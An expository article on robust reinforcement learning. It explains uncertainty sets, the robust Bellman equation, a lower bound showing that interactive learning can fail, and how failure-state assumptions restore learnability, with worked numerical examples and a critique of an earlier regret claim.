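# Failure-state assumptions in robust reinforcement learning

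## Robust reinforcement learning and where its data come from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Robust reinforcement learning aims to train agents that still work when the world behaves somewhat differently from the one they trained in. Such differences are common because engineers often train agents in simulators, which never match the real world exactly. They use simulators because training on real machines is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous.

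Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, trained a four-legged robot to walk entirely in simulation, in about 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card. At each time step, the program received 45 numbers, including joint angles, joint speeds and the commanded velocity, and set target angles for 12 joints. It was rewarded for following joystick commands and penalised for slipping, falling or straining the motors. Each attempt ended after 1,000 time steps, or earlier if the robot fell. One version practised with the friction between foot and floor fixed at 1.0, the other with friction anywhere between 0.6 and 1.0. On real carpet, the two walked about equally well. On a wet vinyl sheet, the robot fell in three of ten trials with the first version and in none with the second. Ten trials per version are too few to settle much, but a harder test also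 suggested that varied training helps. A version that had practised only on flat ground, with no variation, fell in nine of ten attempts to walk across the side of a slope.

Varying the simulator in this way is meant to give good average performance over the conditions that the engineers thought to vary. Robust reinforcement learning in the strict sense aims for good performance under the worst condition in a range, and much of its theory assumes that the agent can train under only one of these conditions.

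A failure state is a state that yields zero reward and that the agent can never leave. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that has collapsed and cannot get up. The first algorithms with proven guarantees for an agent that must explore one environment by itself assumed such a state, or something close to it. Under that assumption, the worst case leads to a state where no decision matters, so the agent has nothing to learn there.

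### States, rewards and values

The standard model of a task like walking is a Markov decision process. It has a set of S states (the situations the agent can be in) and a set of A actions. Time runs in steps from 1 to H, the horizon, and one run of H steps is an episode. At step h the agent is in some state s, takes an action a, receives a reward Rₕ(s, a) between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s, a and h. "Markov" means that how the agent reached s does not affect this probability.

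A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state at every step. The value of a policy in a state is the expected total reward from there to the end of the episode. Since each reward is at most 1, the value lies between 0 and H. Some authors prefer tasks with no fixed end and multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. In their formulas, 1/(1 − γ) roughly takes the place of H.

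If the agent knows the transition probabilities, it can find the best policy by working backwards. At the last step, it picks the action with the highest reward. At each earlier step, it picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected value of the next state.

### The worst case near the training environment

The transition probabilities at deployment may differ from those in the training environment, which are the only ones the agent can practise with. Many papers call the training probabilities the nominal dynamics. Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that value depends on the transition probabilities in a complicated way, so a policy that is best for one set of them may do badly for another, even a close one.

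Robust reinforcement learning addresses this by planning for a set of possible transition probabilities, called the uncertainty set. The set contains all transition probabilities within a chosen distance of those in the training environment, and this distance is its radius, ρ. The robust value of a policy is its expected total reward under the worst-case dynamics, which are the member of the set that is worst for that policy. An optimal robust policy has the highest robust value. Grand-Clément describes the problem as a zero-sum game in which the agent commits to a policy and an adversary then picks the dynamics that minimise its expected total reward. The order matters because the worst-case dynamics depend on the policy. For example, the floor that is worst for a robot with long strides may not be the worst for one that shuffles.

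Distance here usually means total variation distance. For two distributions p and q over next states it is

½ Σ |p(s′) − q(s′)|, summed over all states s′,

which is the amount of probability one has to move to turn p into q. Between the distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) it is ½ (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. With ρ = 0 the uncertainty set shrinks to the training environment and the problem is an ordinary one. With ρ = 1 it contains every possible dynamics, and data from the training environment are of no use. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, stress that this definition allows p to put probability on states to which q gives none. Several earlier papers used a version of the distance that rules this out.

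The problem becomes tractable under one more restriction, which is that the adversary's choice in one state must not limit its choices in others. Without it, the best policy may need to remember its history. Grand-Clément gives an example with two candidate dynamics. Under one, the first action leads to a good state and the second to a bad one, and under the other it is the reverse. A policy without memory can do no better than pick either action with equal probability at every visit, whereas a policy with memory can pick at random once, see where it lands, and choose correctly from then on. Even finding the robust value of a single given policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known method does it in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Grand-Clément's proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, converts the problem of whether a network has a round trip through every point exactly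 once into a question about robust value, for a process where the agent has no choice of action.

Rectangularity removes these difficulties by requiring the uncertainty set to consist of separate sets, one for each state-action pair, so that the worst case for one pair doesn't limit the worst case for another. A looser variant separates the states but not the actions within a state, and *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) treats the stricter version as a special case of it. Rectangularity adds some pessimism because it admits unrealistic cases. A real floor has one coefficient of friction, or a few, but a rectangular set also includes floors that become slippery at exactly the steps where a slip would do the most harm.

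### One step of the calculation

With rectangularity the agent can again work backwards. The rule is the robust Bellman equation, which Garud Iyengar proved for robust problems in 2005. In the finite-horizon form that He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, use, it has two lines:

Qₕ(s, a) = Rₕ(s, a) + min Σ P(s′) Vₕ₊₁(s′), with the minimum over all P in Uₕ(s, a)

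Vₕ(s) = max Qₕ(s, a), with the maximum over all actions a

Here Vₕ(s) is the best robust value obtainable from state s at step h, and Qₕ(s, a) is the best robust value when the agent must begin with action a. Rₕ(s, a) is the immediate reward. Uₕ(s, a) is the part of the uncertainty set for this state and action, and it contains all distributions P over next states within distance ρ of the training environment's distribution. The sum is the expected value of the next state under P, and the minimum is the lowest such value over all P in Uₕ(s, a). After the last step every value is 0. The equation differs from the ordinary Bellman equation only in taking this minimum instead of using a single known P.

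A small case can be worked by hand. Let a robot have two states, steady and stumbling, and let the robust values at the next step be 8 for steady and 5 for stumbling. The robot is steady now, and the radius is 0.1. A step forward earns reward 1 and, in the training environment, leaves the robot steady with probability 0.9 and stumbling with probability 0.1. The ordinary calculation gives

1 + 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.7.

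The adversary may move 0.1 of probability, and does most damage by moving it from steady to stumbling:

1 + 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.4.

The loss of 0.3 is the radius times the difference between the two values, 0.1 × 3. Suppose the robot can also stand still, which earns 0.6 and always keeps it steady in the training environment. The worst case for standing still is 0.6 + 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.3. The worst case for stepping forward is higher, at 8.4, so the robust value of being steady at this step is 8.4.

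The same pattern holds with more than two states. The worst case takes probability ρ away from the next states with the highest values and puts it on the state with the lowest value anywhere in the problem, even if the action could not lead there in training. For example, the robot that stands still never stumbles in the simulator, but in the worst case it stumbles one time in ten.

### Three sources of data

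So far we have assumed that the agent knows the training environment exactly. A learning algorithm has to estimate it from samples, and researchers have studied three ways of collecting them. In all three, the samples come only from the training environment, since nobody can collect data from every environment in the uncertainty set. The three ways differ in the choice of states at which the learner observes the training environment.

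A generative model is a simulator that returns a sampled next state for any state and action the learner chooses. In *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) draw N independent next states for each state and action, N × S × A samples in all. The learner then has equally good information about every state, including those that no policy would ever reach from the start. This is a strong assumption, since even rounding each of the walking robot's 45 readings to ten levels would leave 10⁴⁵ combinations to sample.

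An offline learner receives a fixed set of records, each listing a state, an action, the reward and the next state, and cannot collect more. What it can learn depends on what the people or programs that gathered the data tried, so guarantees need a condition on coverage. Panaganti and colleagues require that no state-action pair be much rarer in the data than it would be under any policy run in the training environment. Other work requires coverage of the states that matter at deployment, which is harder to check because the data don't come from the deployment environment.

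Interactive data collection gives the learner the least help. The agent plays K episodes in the training environment. Before episode k, it chooses a policy πₖ based on the data collected so far, then follows it from the starting state for H steps and records the results. The agent can learn about a state only by reaching it through its own actions, so it has to explore, giving up some immediate reward to gain information. This setting is considered more realistic by He and colleagues when neither a generative model nor a dataset with good coverage is available. It is also closest to what practitioners do. For example, Naik and colleagues ran 8,192 simulations in parallel, and a single agent learned from the walking and falling in all of them. However, the worst-case dynamics may lead to states that the agent seldom or never reaches in training, a problem that Lu and colleagues call support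 shift.

The word "simulator" can refer to either a training environment for interactive data collection or a generative model. If the agent can only start at the beginning and act from there, the simulator is a training environment. It is a generative model only if the learner can set it to any state.

### Measuring what the agent has learned

V(π) is the robust value of policy π from the starting state, and V⋆ is the highest robust value that any policy attains. A policy is ε-optimal if V⋆ − V(π) is at most ε. Sample complexity is the amount of data an algorithm needs to output such a policy. It is counted in individual samples for a generative model or an offline dataset, while Lu and colleagues count episodes for interactive data collection.

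Planning for the worst case need not raise this number. Shi and colleagues proved that, with a generative model and total variation distance, the number of samples needed is, up to logarithmic factors,

SA / ((1 − γ)² · max{1 − γ, ρ} · ε²).

The sample complexity of the ordinary problem is SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²). The robust problem has the same sample complexity when the radius ρ is smaller than 1 − γ, and it needs fewer samples as ρ grows beyond that point. So if robust learning is hard with interactive data collection, the worst-case objective alone does not explain the difficulty.

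For an agent that learns as it goes there is a second measure, robust regret. It adds up, over all K episodes, how far each policy fell short:

Regret(K) = Σ (V⋆ − V(πₖ)), summed over k = 1, …, K.

If this sum stays below c√K for some constant c, the average shortfall per episode is at most c/√K, and a policy drawn at random from the K that the agent played has an expected shortfall no larger than that. This shortfall drops below ε once K exceeds c²/ε², so a bound on regret gives a bound on sample complexity. If the regret grows in proportion to K, the average shortfall never shrinks, so the agent is not learning what it needs.

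Both terms in the sum are robust values, which describe performance under the worst-case dynamics, but the agent collects all its rewards in the training environment. In ordinary reinforcement learning, regret compares policies by their expected reward in the environment where the agent trains, so the agent can partly judge how well it is doing from the rewards it collects. It cannot judge its robust regret this way. Suppose the best robust value is 8, and a robot keeps to a policy whose robust value is 7 because it has never learned to recover from a slip. On the dry simulated floor, it may never slip and may collect the full reward in every episode, but after a thousand episodes its robust regret is 1,000.

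## Why practice in the training environment can be insufficient

A robot trained on a dry simulated floor might still learn to recover from slipping if it tried enough unusual movements to make itself slip. Such exploration is the standard way to get missing experience in reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues constructed a small task in which exploration cannot work, because no policy takes the agent to the one state it needs to learn about.

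### A state that training never visits

The task has two states, good and bad, and two actions, 0 and 1. An episode lasts three steps and starts in the good state. Each step earns a reward of 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state, whichever action the agent takes. In the training environment, the good state always leads back to itself. From the bad state at step 2, one action leads to the good state with probability p, and the other with a lower probability q.

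The task has two versions, M₀ and M₁, which are identical except that action 0 is better in M₀ and action 1 is better in M₁. The agent does not know which action is better. For example, the bad state could be a robot lying on the floor with two ways of trying to stand up, one much more reliable than the other. The robot can get up, so its choice of action matters and the bad state is not a failure state.

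The argument works for any p and q with 0 < q < p < 1 and any radius ρ up to q, so that the adversary can subtract the full ρ from either probability. This example uses p = 0.9, q = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. Without an adversary, every policy stays in the good state and earns 3, so there is nothing to learn.

### The robust values

The robust Bellman equation gives the values backwards from the last step. At step 3 only the immediate reward is left, so the good state is worth 1 and the bad state is worth 0.

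At step 2, the adversary can move 0.2 of probability from the good state to the bad one. If the agent is in the good state, its robust value is

1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.8.

If the agent is in the bad state, the adversary lowers the agent's chance of getting back by 0.2. The better action then has value 0 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, and the worse action has value 0 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1.

At step 1 the agent is in the good state. The bad state is worth at most 0.7 at the next step and the good state is worth 1.8, so the worst case again moves 0.2 of probability to the bad state, whatever the agent would do there. The robust value of the whole episode is

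1 + 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 2.58 with the better action in the bad state,

1 + 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 2.46 with the worse one.

The difference of 0.12 is the probability of being in the bad state at step 2 (0.2) times the amount by which the action changes the chance of getting back (0.6). No other decision affects the robust value, because the two actions do the same thing in the good state and the episode is about to end at step 3.

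### Why no algorithm can do better than guess

In every training episode, the agent is in the good state three times and earns 1 each time. This is true in both M₀ and M₁ and under every policy, so a learner could not distinguish the two versions even from the records of a million episodes.

Suppose that in some episode the agent's policy would take action 0 in the bad state with probability x. This policy falls short of the best robust value by 0.12 × (1 − x) in M₀ and by 0.12 × x in M₁, so the two shortfalls add up to 0.12 for every x. The learner may change x between episodes, but it has the same data in both versions, so it changes x the same way in both. Over K episodes, its expected regrets in M₀ and M₁ therefore add up to 0.12K, and at least one of them is 0.06K or more. For general p, q and ρ, the larger expected regret is at least ρ(p − q)K/2 by the same argument.

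An algorithm that always picks action 0 has no regret in M₀, but it loses 0.12 per episode in M₁, and training never reveals the loss. Tossing a coin to choose the action in the bad state guarantees a robust value of 2.52 in both versions, and no learner can guarantee more. Any learner's regret in the less favourable version is therefore at least 60 after 1,000 episodes and at least 60,000 after a million. For any ε below 0.06, no number of episodes is enough to guarantee an ε-optimal policy. In a 2024 workshop version of their paper, Lu and colleagues accordingly list the sample complexity of the general problem as "intractable".

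Longer tasks can lose more. To show this, Lu and colleagues join H copies of the task end to end, which makes an episode of 3H steps. At the first step of each copy, they let the bad state earn 1 and lead to the good state, so the way one copy ends has no effect on the next and the losses simply add up. With ten copies and the numbers above, the best robust value is 25.8, and in one of the two versions the learner loses at least 0.6 per episode on average. The general theorem is that for every algorithm there is a task on which

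expected Regret(K) ≥ c · ρHK

for some constant c > 0 that does not depend on ρ, H or K. The regret therefore grows in proportion to K.

The bound also grows with the radius, whereas Shi and colleagues found that a larger radius can reduce the number of samples needed with a generative model. A larger radius makes the values of different states more alike, which helps a learner that can sample every state. But the bad state is also visited more often in the worst case, and an agent that has never been there gains nothing from the values being more alike.

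### Why other sources of data solve the same task

The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with positive probability. In training, the good state can lead only to itself, but under the worst-case dynamics it can also lead to the bad state. This is a simple example of support shift, and it does harm only because the learner cannot choose where to collect data.

With a generative model, the learner can sample next states directly from the bad state. A few samples then distinguish M₀ from M₁ with high probability, which unlimited practice in the training environment cannot do. If the learner draws ten next states for action 0 at step 2, on average nine are the good state in M₀ and three in M₁. If it chooses M₀ when at least seven are good and M₁ otherwise, its probability of error is below 0.02 in either version.

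The existing guarantees for generative models did not cover this case because they used the version of total variation distance that rules out new next states. Lu and colleagues proved that the worst-case formula behind those guarantees also holds without this restriction, so the guarantees also apply to this case.

An offline dataset also works if it contains enough records of both actions in the bad state. Episodes that begin in the good state cannot provide these records, so somebody has to put the agent in the bad state first, for instance by laying the robot on the floor. Coverage of the training environment alone is not enough. The condition of Panaganti and colleagues compares the data with what policies do in training, and since no policy reaches the bad state there, a dataset with no records of that state would satisfy the condition.

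Engineers who can set their simulator to any state can avoid the problem in the same way, by starting some episodes in the bad state. They would need to know which states to choose, and this is easy with two states but much harder with the walking robot.

Some earlier work on learning from interaction avoided the difficulty by assuming that the learner has a policy that explores well. Lu and colleagues point to two algorithms from 2021 that make this assumption, one by Yue Wang and Shaofeng Zou and one by Kishan Panaganti Badrinath and Dileep Kalathil. No policy explores well in the two-state task.

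### States that training reaches too rarely

Practice can be insufficient even when the training environment is random enough to reach every state eventually, as real simulators perhaps are. Lu and colleagues show this by changing the probability that the good state leads to the bad one in training from zero to 2⁻ᴴ, where H is the number of steps in an episode. The agent then needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with H to learn anything about the bad state.

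For an episode of 30 steps, the probability of reaching the bad state is about one in a billion per step. The agent has at most 30 chances per episode, so on average it needs at least 36 million episodes to reach the state once, and one visit shows the result of only one attempt with one action. A fast simulator could run that many episodes in about 4,400 rounds with 8,192 copies in parallel, as Naik and colleagues had. For an episode of 60 steps, the same calculation gives 19 quadrillion episodes, which is more than any simulator can run.

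The robust loss barely differs, because the worst case sends the agent to the bad state with a probability just above 0.2 instead of exactly 0.2. The change also defeats the proposal to forbid the adversary from introducing new next states, since the bad state is no longer new and the adversary can make it common.

He and colleagues call this problem an information deficit and contrast it with ordinary reinforcement learning, where such rare states usually have a negligible effect. In the example above, an agent that behaves as badly as possible in a state it reaches with a probability of at most 30 × 2⁻³⁰ per episode loses less than a millionth of a unit of reward on average. In the robust problem, behaving badly in the same state can substantially reduce the agent's value.

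### An earlier claim of efficient learning

These results contradict an earlier paper, *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which claimed that an agent can learn a robust policy efficiently by interaction alone, with regret of at most order H²S√(AK), up to logarithmic factors. Dong and colleagues had in mind a company that trains a policy on its own system for clients who, for privacy reasons, will not say how their systems differ. Their only assumption about the training environment was that every transition has a positive probability, and they suspected that even this was unnecessary, because the size of the probabilities does not appear in their bound. The claim also appears in the abstract of the later version, *Online Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024).

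The algorithm encourages exploration in a common way, by adding a bonus to the estimated value of each state-action pair. The bonus shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of earlier visits to the pair (or 1 if there were none). Bounding the regret requires summing these bonuses over all episodes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the sum grows slowly because each visit that adds a bonus also raises N. If the agent visits a pair once per episode, the bonuses are roughly proportional to 1, 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on, and K such terms add up to less than 2√K.

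In the robust problem, however, the relevant bonuses lie on the path the agent would take under shifted dynamics. Visits on that path are hypothetical, so they do not raise N. Dong and colleagues nevertheless applied the lemma for real visits. In the two-state task, N stays at zero for the bad state, so the term stays at 1 in every episode. The shifted dynamics lead there with probability 0.2, so the state contributes 0.2K to the sum. That is 2,000 after 10,000 episodes, whereas the lemma would allow less than 200 for a pair visited once per episode.

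Lu et al. identify the misuse of this lemma as an essential flaw that invalidates the claimed regret. He et al. also conclude that the claimed regret is invalid. They report essential flaws in the proofs of two lemmas in the 2024 version but do not describe the errors.

No proof could establish the bound, because the two-state task satisfies the assumption that all transitions have positive probability, even when the probability of reaching the bad state is tiny. The claimed bound does not depend on how small the probabilities are, so it would have to hold even when the bad state is so unlikely that the agent will almost certainly not see it in K episodes. The regret in one of the two versions is then close to 0.06K or higher, which for large K exceeds any fixed multiple of √K, even with the logarithmic factors.

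The experiments of Dong and colleagues are compatible with the lower bound. They trained agents on a five-by-five grid, where a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.9, and tested them with perturbed moves at radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The robust agent earned more reward than the non-robust one at every radius. But one move in ten already went astray during training, so the agent could practise in the cells where the perturbed moves took it. The lower bound rules out a guarantee for all tasks but allows success on tasks like this one, where training often reaches the states that matter. The visitation ratio of He and colleagues quantifies this condition.

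## What the assumption says

The two-state task is hard because the worst case leads to a state where the agent's decisions still matter. Failure-state assumptions require the task to contain a state that is at least as bad as any other and where no decision matters. Nothing the adversary does can then be more damaging than sending the agent there. Versions of this requirement differ mainly in how strictly they require the agent to stay in that state.

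### Four versions, from strict to loose

Panaganti and colleagues introduced the strictest version to avoid a costly calculation in large state spaces. It requires a state f such that

R(f, a) = 0 and P(f | f, a) = 1, for every action a and every P in the uncertainty set.

Here P(f | f, a) is the probability of staying in f after action a. A fallen robot would be in a failure state if it earned no reward on the floor and could not get up under any dynamics in the set. Later papers, including *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025), still use this version.

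With total variation distance as defined earlier, the strict version cannot hold for any positive radius unless the uncertainty set makes an exception for f. Even if the robot always stays down in training, the set contains dynamics under which it gets up with probability ρ, because the adversary may move that much probability. Panaganti and colleagues avoid this problem by using the version of the distance that rules out next states that cannot occur in training. A state that always leads to itself in training then does so under every member of the set.

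*Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Xu, 2024) requires only that f has zero reward and always leads to itself in the training environment. The robot cannot get up in the simulator, but some dynamics in the uncertainty set may allow it to.

Lu and colleagues replace the single state with a set of zero-reward states that the agent can never leave in training. This allows the fallen robot to roll from its back onto its side, as long as it receives no reward in either position and never stands up. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) gives each agent its own set of such states.

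None of these versions requires that the agent can reach a failure state in training, but a proof in *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (2026) assumes that the failure state is one of the possible next states in training.

The loosest version, which Lu and colleagues call vanishing minimal value, is a condition on values:

min V₁(s) = 0, with the minimum over all states s.

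Under the assumption, some state has a best robust value of zero at step 1. Lu and colleagues add that the agent must not start in such a state. If it did, every policy would have a robust value of zero and there would be nothing to learn.

### Why the adversary does not move the agent out

In Liu and Xu's version, the adversary could let the fallen robot get up with probability ρ, but this could only help the agent. A robot that stays in f earns exactly 0, and no state has a value below 0 because rewards are never negative.

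The same reasoning proves that a failure state implies vanishing minimal value. After the last step every value is 0. Suppose that f has value 0 at step h + 1. The robust Bellman equation for step h gives

Qₕ(f, a) = 0 + min Σ P(s′) Vₕ₊₁(s′).

The training dynamics belong to the uncertainty set and lead from f to f with certainty, so the minimum is at most Vₕ₊₁(f) = 0. It cannot be negative, so it is 0 for every action, and therefore Vₕ(f) = 0. Working back to step 1 gives V₁(f) = 0, and no state can have a lower value. The proof is the same for a set of failure states, because the training dynamics lead from any state in the set to a state in the set, and all of these have value 0.

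Each of the four versions therefore implies the next.

### Zero value without a failure state

The converse is false, as Lu and colleagues show with a task that has two states, one action and two steps. The agent earns 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. In training, an agent in state 1 moves to state 2 with probability ρ and otherwise stays, while an agent in state 2 always stays. Neither is a failure state, since the agent can leave state 1 and earns a reward in state 2.

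With ρ = 0.2, an agent that starts in state 1 earns 0.2 on average in training. The adversary can move exactly enough probability to cancel the escape, so the robust value of state 1 is

0 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0.

The robust value of state 2 is 1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.8. If the agent starts in state 2, the task satisfies vanishing minimal value.

Before the last step, a state has a best robust value of zero exactly when every action there earns nothing and leads, in training, to zero-value states with probability at least 1 − ρ. The adversary can then redirect the remaining probability to those states. For example, if a robot on the floor gets up with probability 0.1 at each step, whatever it tries, then with a radius of 0.2 its robust value is the same as if it could never get up.

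The bad state in the previous section's hard task does not meet this condition, because each of its actions leads back to the good state with probability greater than the radius.

### What a value of zero implies

The condition covers every policy because V₁(s) is the best robust value any policy can achieve from s. If V₁(s) = 0 and rewards are never negative, every policy has a robust value of 0 from s. Nonnegative rewards have an expected total of zero only if the agent is certain to earn nothing, so in the worst case no policy can earn anything from s.

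The condition also carries over to later steps. A state can have value 0 at step 1 only if the worst case leads from it to states that have value 0 at step 2, and so on to the end of the episode. So every step has a zero-value state, though not necessarily the same one. *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (Zheng and Lin, 2025) studies several agents and directly assumes that the minimum value is zero for every joint policy, step and player.

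Requiring only that some policy earn nothing would not be enough. Suppose the worse action in the hard task leads back to the good state with probability 0.2 instead of 0.3. The adversary can reduce this probability to zero, so a policy that takes the worse action has a robust value of zero in the bad state. But the better action is still worth 0.7 there, so by the argument of the previous section, the learner loses at least 0.07 per episode on average in one of the two versions.

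### Why the number zero does not matter

*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes the lowest robust value as "normalized to zero". The choice of zero is a convention. Suppose we add 1 to every reward, including the reward in the failure state. Every policy then earns H more per episode under all dynamics, so the worst-case dynamics, the ranking of policies and the regret stay the same. The failure state now has value H at step 1, which violates the assumption as written, but the problem is no harder, because a learner that knows about the change can subtract 1 from each reward and proceed as before.

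The learner needs two facts about the failure state: no other state has a lower value, and no action taken in the failure state changes its value.

The first of these can fail if rewards can be negative. Suppose a fallen robot receives a reward of 0, while a walking robot's penalties for straining its motors exceed the reward it earns. Falling then gives a higher return than continuing to walk, so the adversary, which minimizes the return, keeps the robot upright.

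Shifting the rewards cannot guarantee the second. In the hard task, with its original probabilities, the better action in the bad state is worth 0.7 at step 2 and the worse one 0.1. If we subtract 0.7 from every reward at that step, the best value of the good state becomes 1.1 and that of the bad state becomes 0, so the lowest value at step 2 is zero, as the assumption requires. But the worse action is now worth −0.6, so the choice matters as much as before, and the learner still loses at least 0.06 per episode in one of the two versions. Because the subtraction made some rewards negative, a best value of zero no longer means that every action is equally good.

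### Adding a failure state by hand

If a task has no failure state, one can try to add a state f that gives zero reward, always leads to itself and cannot be reached in training. When ρ = 0 this is harmless, because the agent never visits f and the adversary cannot send it there. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assumption does not restrict ordinary reinforcement learning. Zheng and Lin likewise note that adding such a state does not change the best policy or its value in the training environment.

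When ρ is positive, adding f changes the problem. The uncertainty set now includes dynamics that lead to f, so the adversary can send the agent there from any other state with probability ρ. In the hard task with ρ = 0.2, the good state is still worth 1.8 at step 2, because f and the bad state are both worth 0 at step 3. At step 1, the adversary now prefers f, which is worth 0, to the bad state, and the robust value of the whole episode becomes

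1 + 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.44.

Without the failure state f, the value was 2.58 if the agent took the better action in the bad state and 2.46 if it took the worse one. With f, the value is 2.44 whatever the agent would do there, so every policy is optimal and the regret is zero from the first episode. The difficulty has disappeared only because the objective has changed, and the agent has still learned nothing about getting up.

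An agent that knew the training environment exactly could choose the same actions with or without f. In both cases the adversary takes probability ρ away from the best next states, and the only difference is where it puts this probability. Adding f therefore lowers the values of all actions at a given step by the same amount, so the best action in each state stays the best. In the bad state at step 2, for instance, the two actions are still worth 0.7 and 0.1. But the choice between them no longer affects the value from the starting state. Regret is computed from that value, so a learner can have no regret in the new problem and still choose the wrong action in the bad state.

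The new objective is also much more pessimistic in long tasks. For the 30-step task made of ten copies of the hard one, the best robust value was 25.8. With an added failure state it is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8²⁹ ≈ 4.99,

because at every step the adversary can end all further earnings with probability 0.2. A reward ten steps ahead counts for only about a tenth of its size.

Lu and colleagues add a failure state to solve a different problem, in which later rewards count for less and the adversary can use only next states that can occur in training. That problem's original objective already includes the extra pessimism. An engineer who adds a failure state to a robust task, however, is assuming that the real robot may break down permanently at any step, with probability ρ.

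## How failure states keep the worst case within the training data

Suppose an action can lead to three next states with robust values 10, 4 and 0, and the third is a failure state. In training, the action leads to them with probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so the agent never sees the failure state after taking it. The expected value of the next state is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 in training, and 5.6 in the worst case with a radius of 0.2. Two of the three ways to calculate the 5.6 use only next states that occur in training.

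### The adversary's best move

The most direct way is to follow the adversary, which, as before, moves probability from the best next state to the worst state. It may move 0.2, so the probabilities become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the expected value is

0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 5.6.

If the best next state has less probability than the radius, the adversary takes all of it and moves on to the second best. With a radius of 0.7, for example, it would take 0.6 from the state worth 10 and 0.1 from the state worth 4, which leaves an expected value of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. The software by He and colleagues does this by sorting the states by value and shifting probability from the top of the list to the bottom, which is faster than searching numerically for the worst case.

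In the example, only the failure state became more likely. He and colleagues state this as a general property of tasks with failure states. Let P⁰ be the training dynamics and Pʷ the worst-case dynamics for some policy. Then

Pʷ(s′ | s, a) ≤ P⁰(s′ | s, a)

for every state s, every action a and every next state s′ that is not a failure state.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the worst case made some state with a positive value more likely than it is in training. The adversary could then move the excess probability to a failure state. This would not increase the distance from the training dynamics, because the first state would return to its training probability and the failure state's probability would change by no more than the same amount. But the expected value would fall, so the original dynamics were not the worst case.

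This proof does not cover ordinary states whose value is zero under the given policy. The adversary gains nothing by choosing a failure state over one of these, so some worst-case dynamics may make the ordinary state more likely. This does no harm, because the uncertainty set also contains equally bad dynamics that make a failure state more likely instead.

The definition of distance matters more, because the proof needs the version of total variation distance that lets the adversary introduce new next states. Under the narrower version, the adversary in the example could not use the failure state, which has a training probability of zero. Its best move would be to shift 0.2 of the probability from the state worth 10 to the state worth 4. This would make an ordinary state more likely and give a worst case of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4. He and colleagues use the narrower definition, but their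 proof works in general only with the wider one, or if a failure state is always among the possible next states in training.

### Why rare states stay unimportant

The single-step inequality extends to whole episodes. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so if the worst case raises none of these, it cannot raise the product. The agent also cannot reach an ordinary state through a failure state, because the training dynamics never lead out of the failure states and, by the inequality, neither do the worst-case dynamics. At any given step, a policy is therefore no more likely to be in an ordinary state under the worst-case dynamics than in training.

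A failure state removes the difficulty with states that training reaches too rarely. In the modified hard task, the adversary could make the bad state common although training almost never led there. If the task also has a failure state, the adversary sends the agent there instead, and the bad state remains as rare as in training. Mistakes in the bad state then reduce the expected return no more than they would in ordinary reinforcement learning.

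An agent can therefore learn from its own training which decisions matter. If its policy often reaches a state in the worst case, it reaches that state at least as often in training, so the agent collects data about it. If the policy seldom reaches a state in training, mistakes there have little effect on the robust value. Failure states are the exception, since the policy can reach them much more often in the worst case than in training, but the agent has no useful decision to make in them.

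He and colleagues attribute the benefit to knowing in advance where the probability will go, even though the adversary still changes the dynamics by the full radius. This property holds for total variation distance but not for the other two distances they study.

### The term that depends on unseen states

The calculation above lists the failure state explicitly. A learning algorithm can avoid this by using a dual formula, which replaces the search for the worst distribution with a search for a single number η. For total variation distance, Lu and colleagues prove that the worst-case expected value of the next state is

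max { η − E[(η − V)₊] − ρ (η − min V)₊ }, with the maximum over all η from 0 to H.

Here V is the value of the next state, E is the expectation under the training dynamics, and (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The term min V is the lowest value of any state at the next step, including states the action never leads to in training.

One can derive the formula by treating η as a threshold and calling (η − V)₊ the shortfall, the amount by which the next state's value falls below η. Under any dynamics, the expected value is at least η minus the expected shortfall. Dynamics in the uncertainty set move at most ρ of the training probability to other states. The shortfall lies between 0 and (η − min V)₊, so this can raise its expectation by at most ρ (η − min V)₊. The expression in braces is therefore a lower bound on the worst case for every η. The bound is exact when η is the value at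 which the adversary stops taking probability away, because all the remaining probability then lies on states worth η or less, and all the probability that moved went from a shortfall of zero to the largest possible one.

The learner can estimate E[(η − V)₊] by recording where the action leads in training. It cannot estimate min V this way if the state with the lowest value never appears. This is exactly what goes wrong in the hard task. At step 1, training always leads to the good state, which is worth 1.8 at step 2. With η = 1.8 the shortfall in training is zero, and the formula gives

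1.8 − 0 − 0.2 × (1.8 − min V) = 1.44 + 0.2 × min V.

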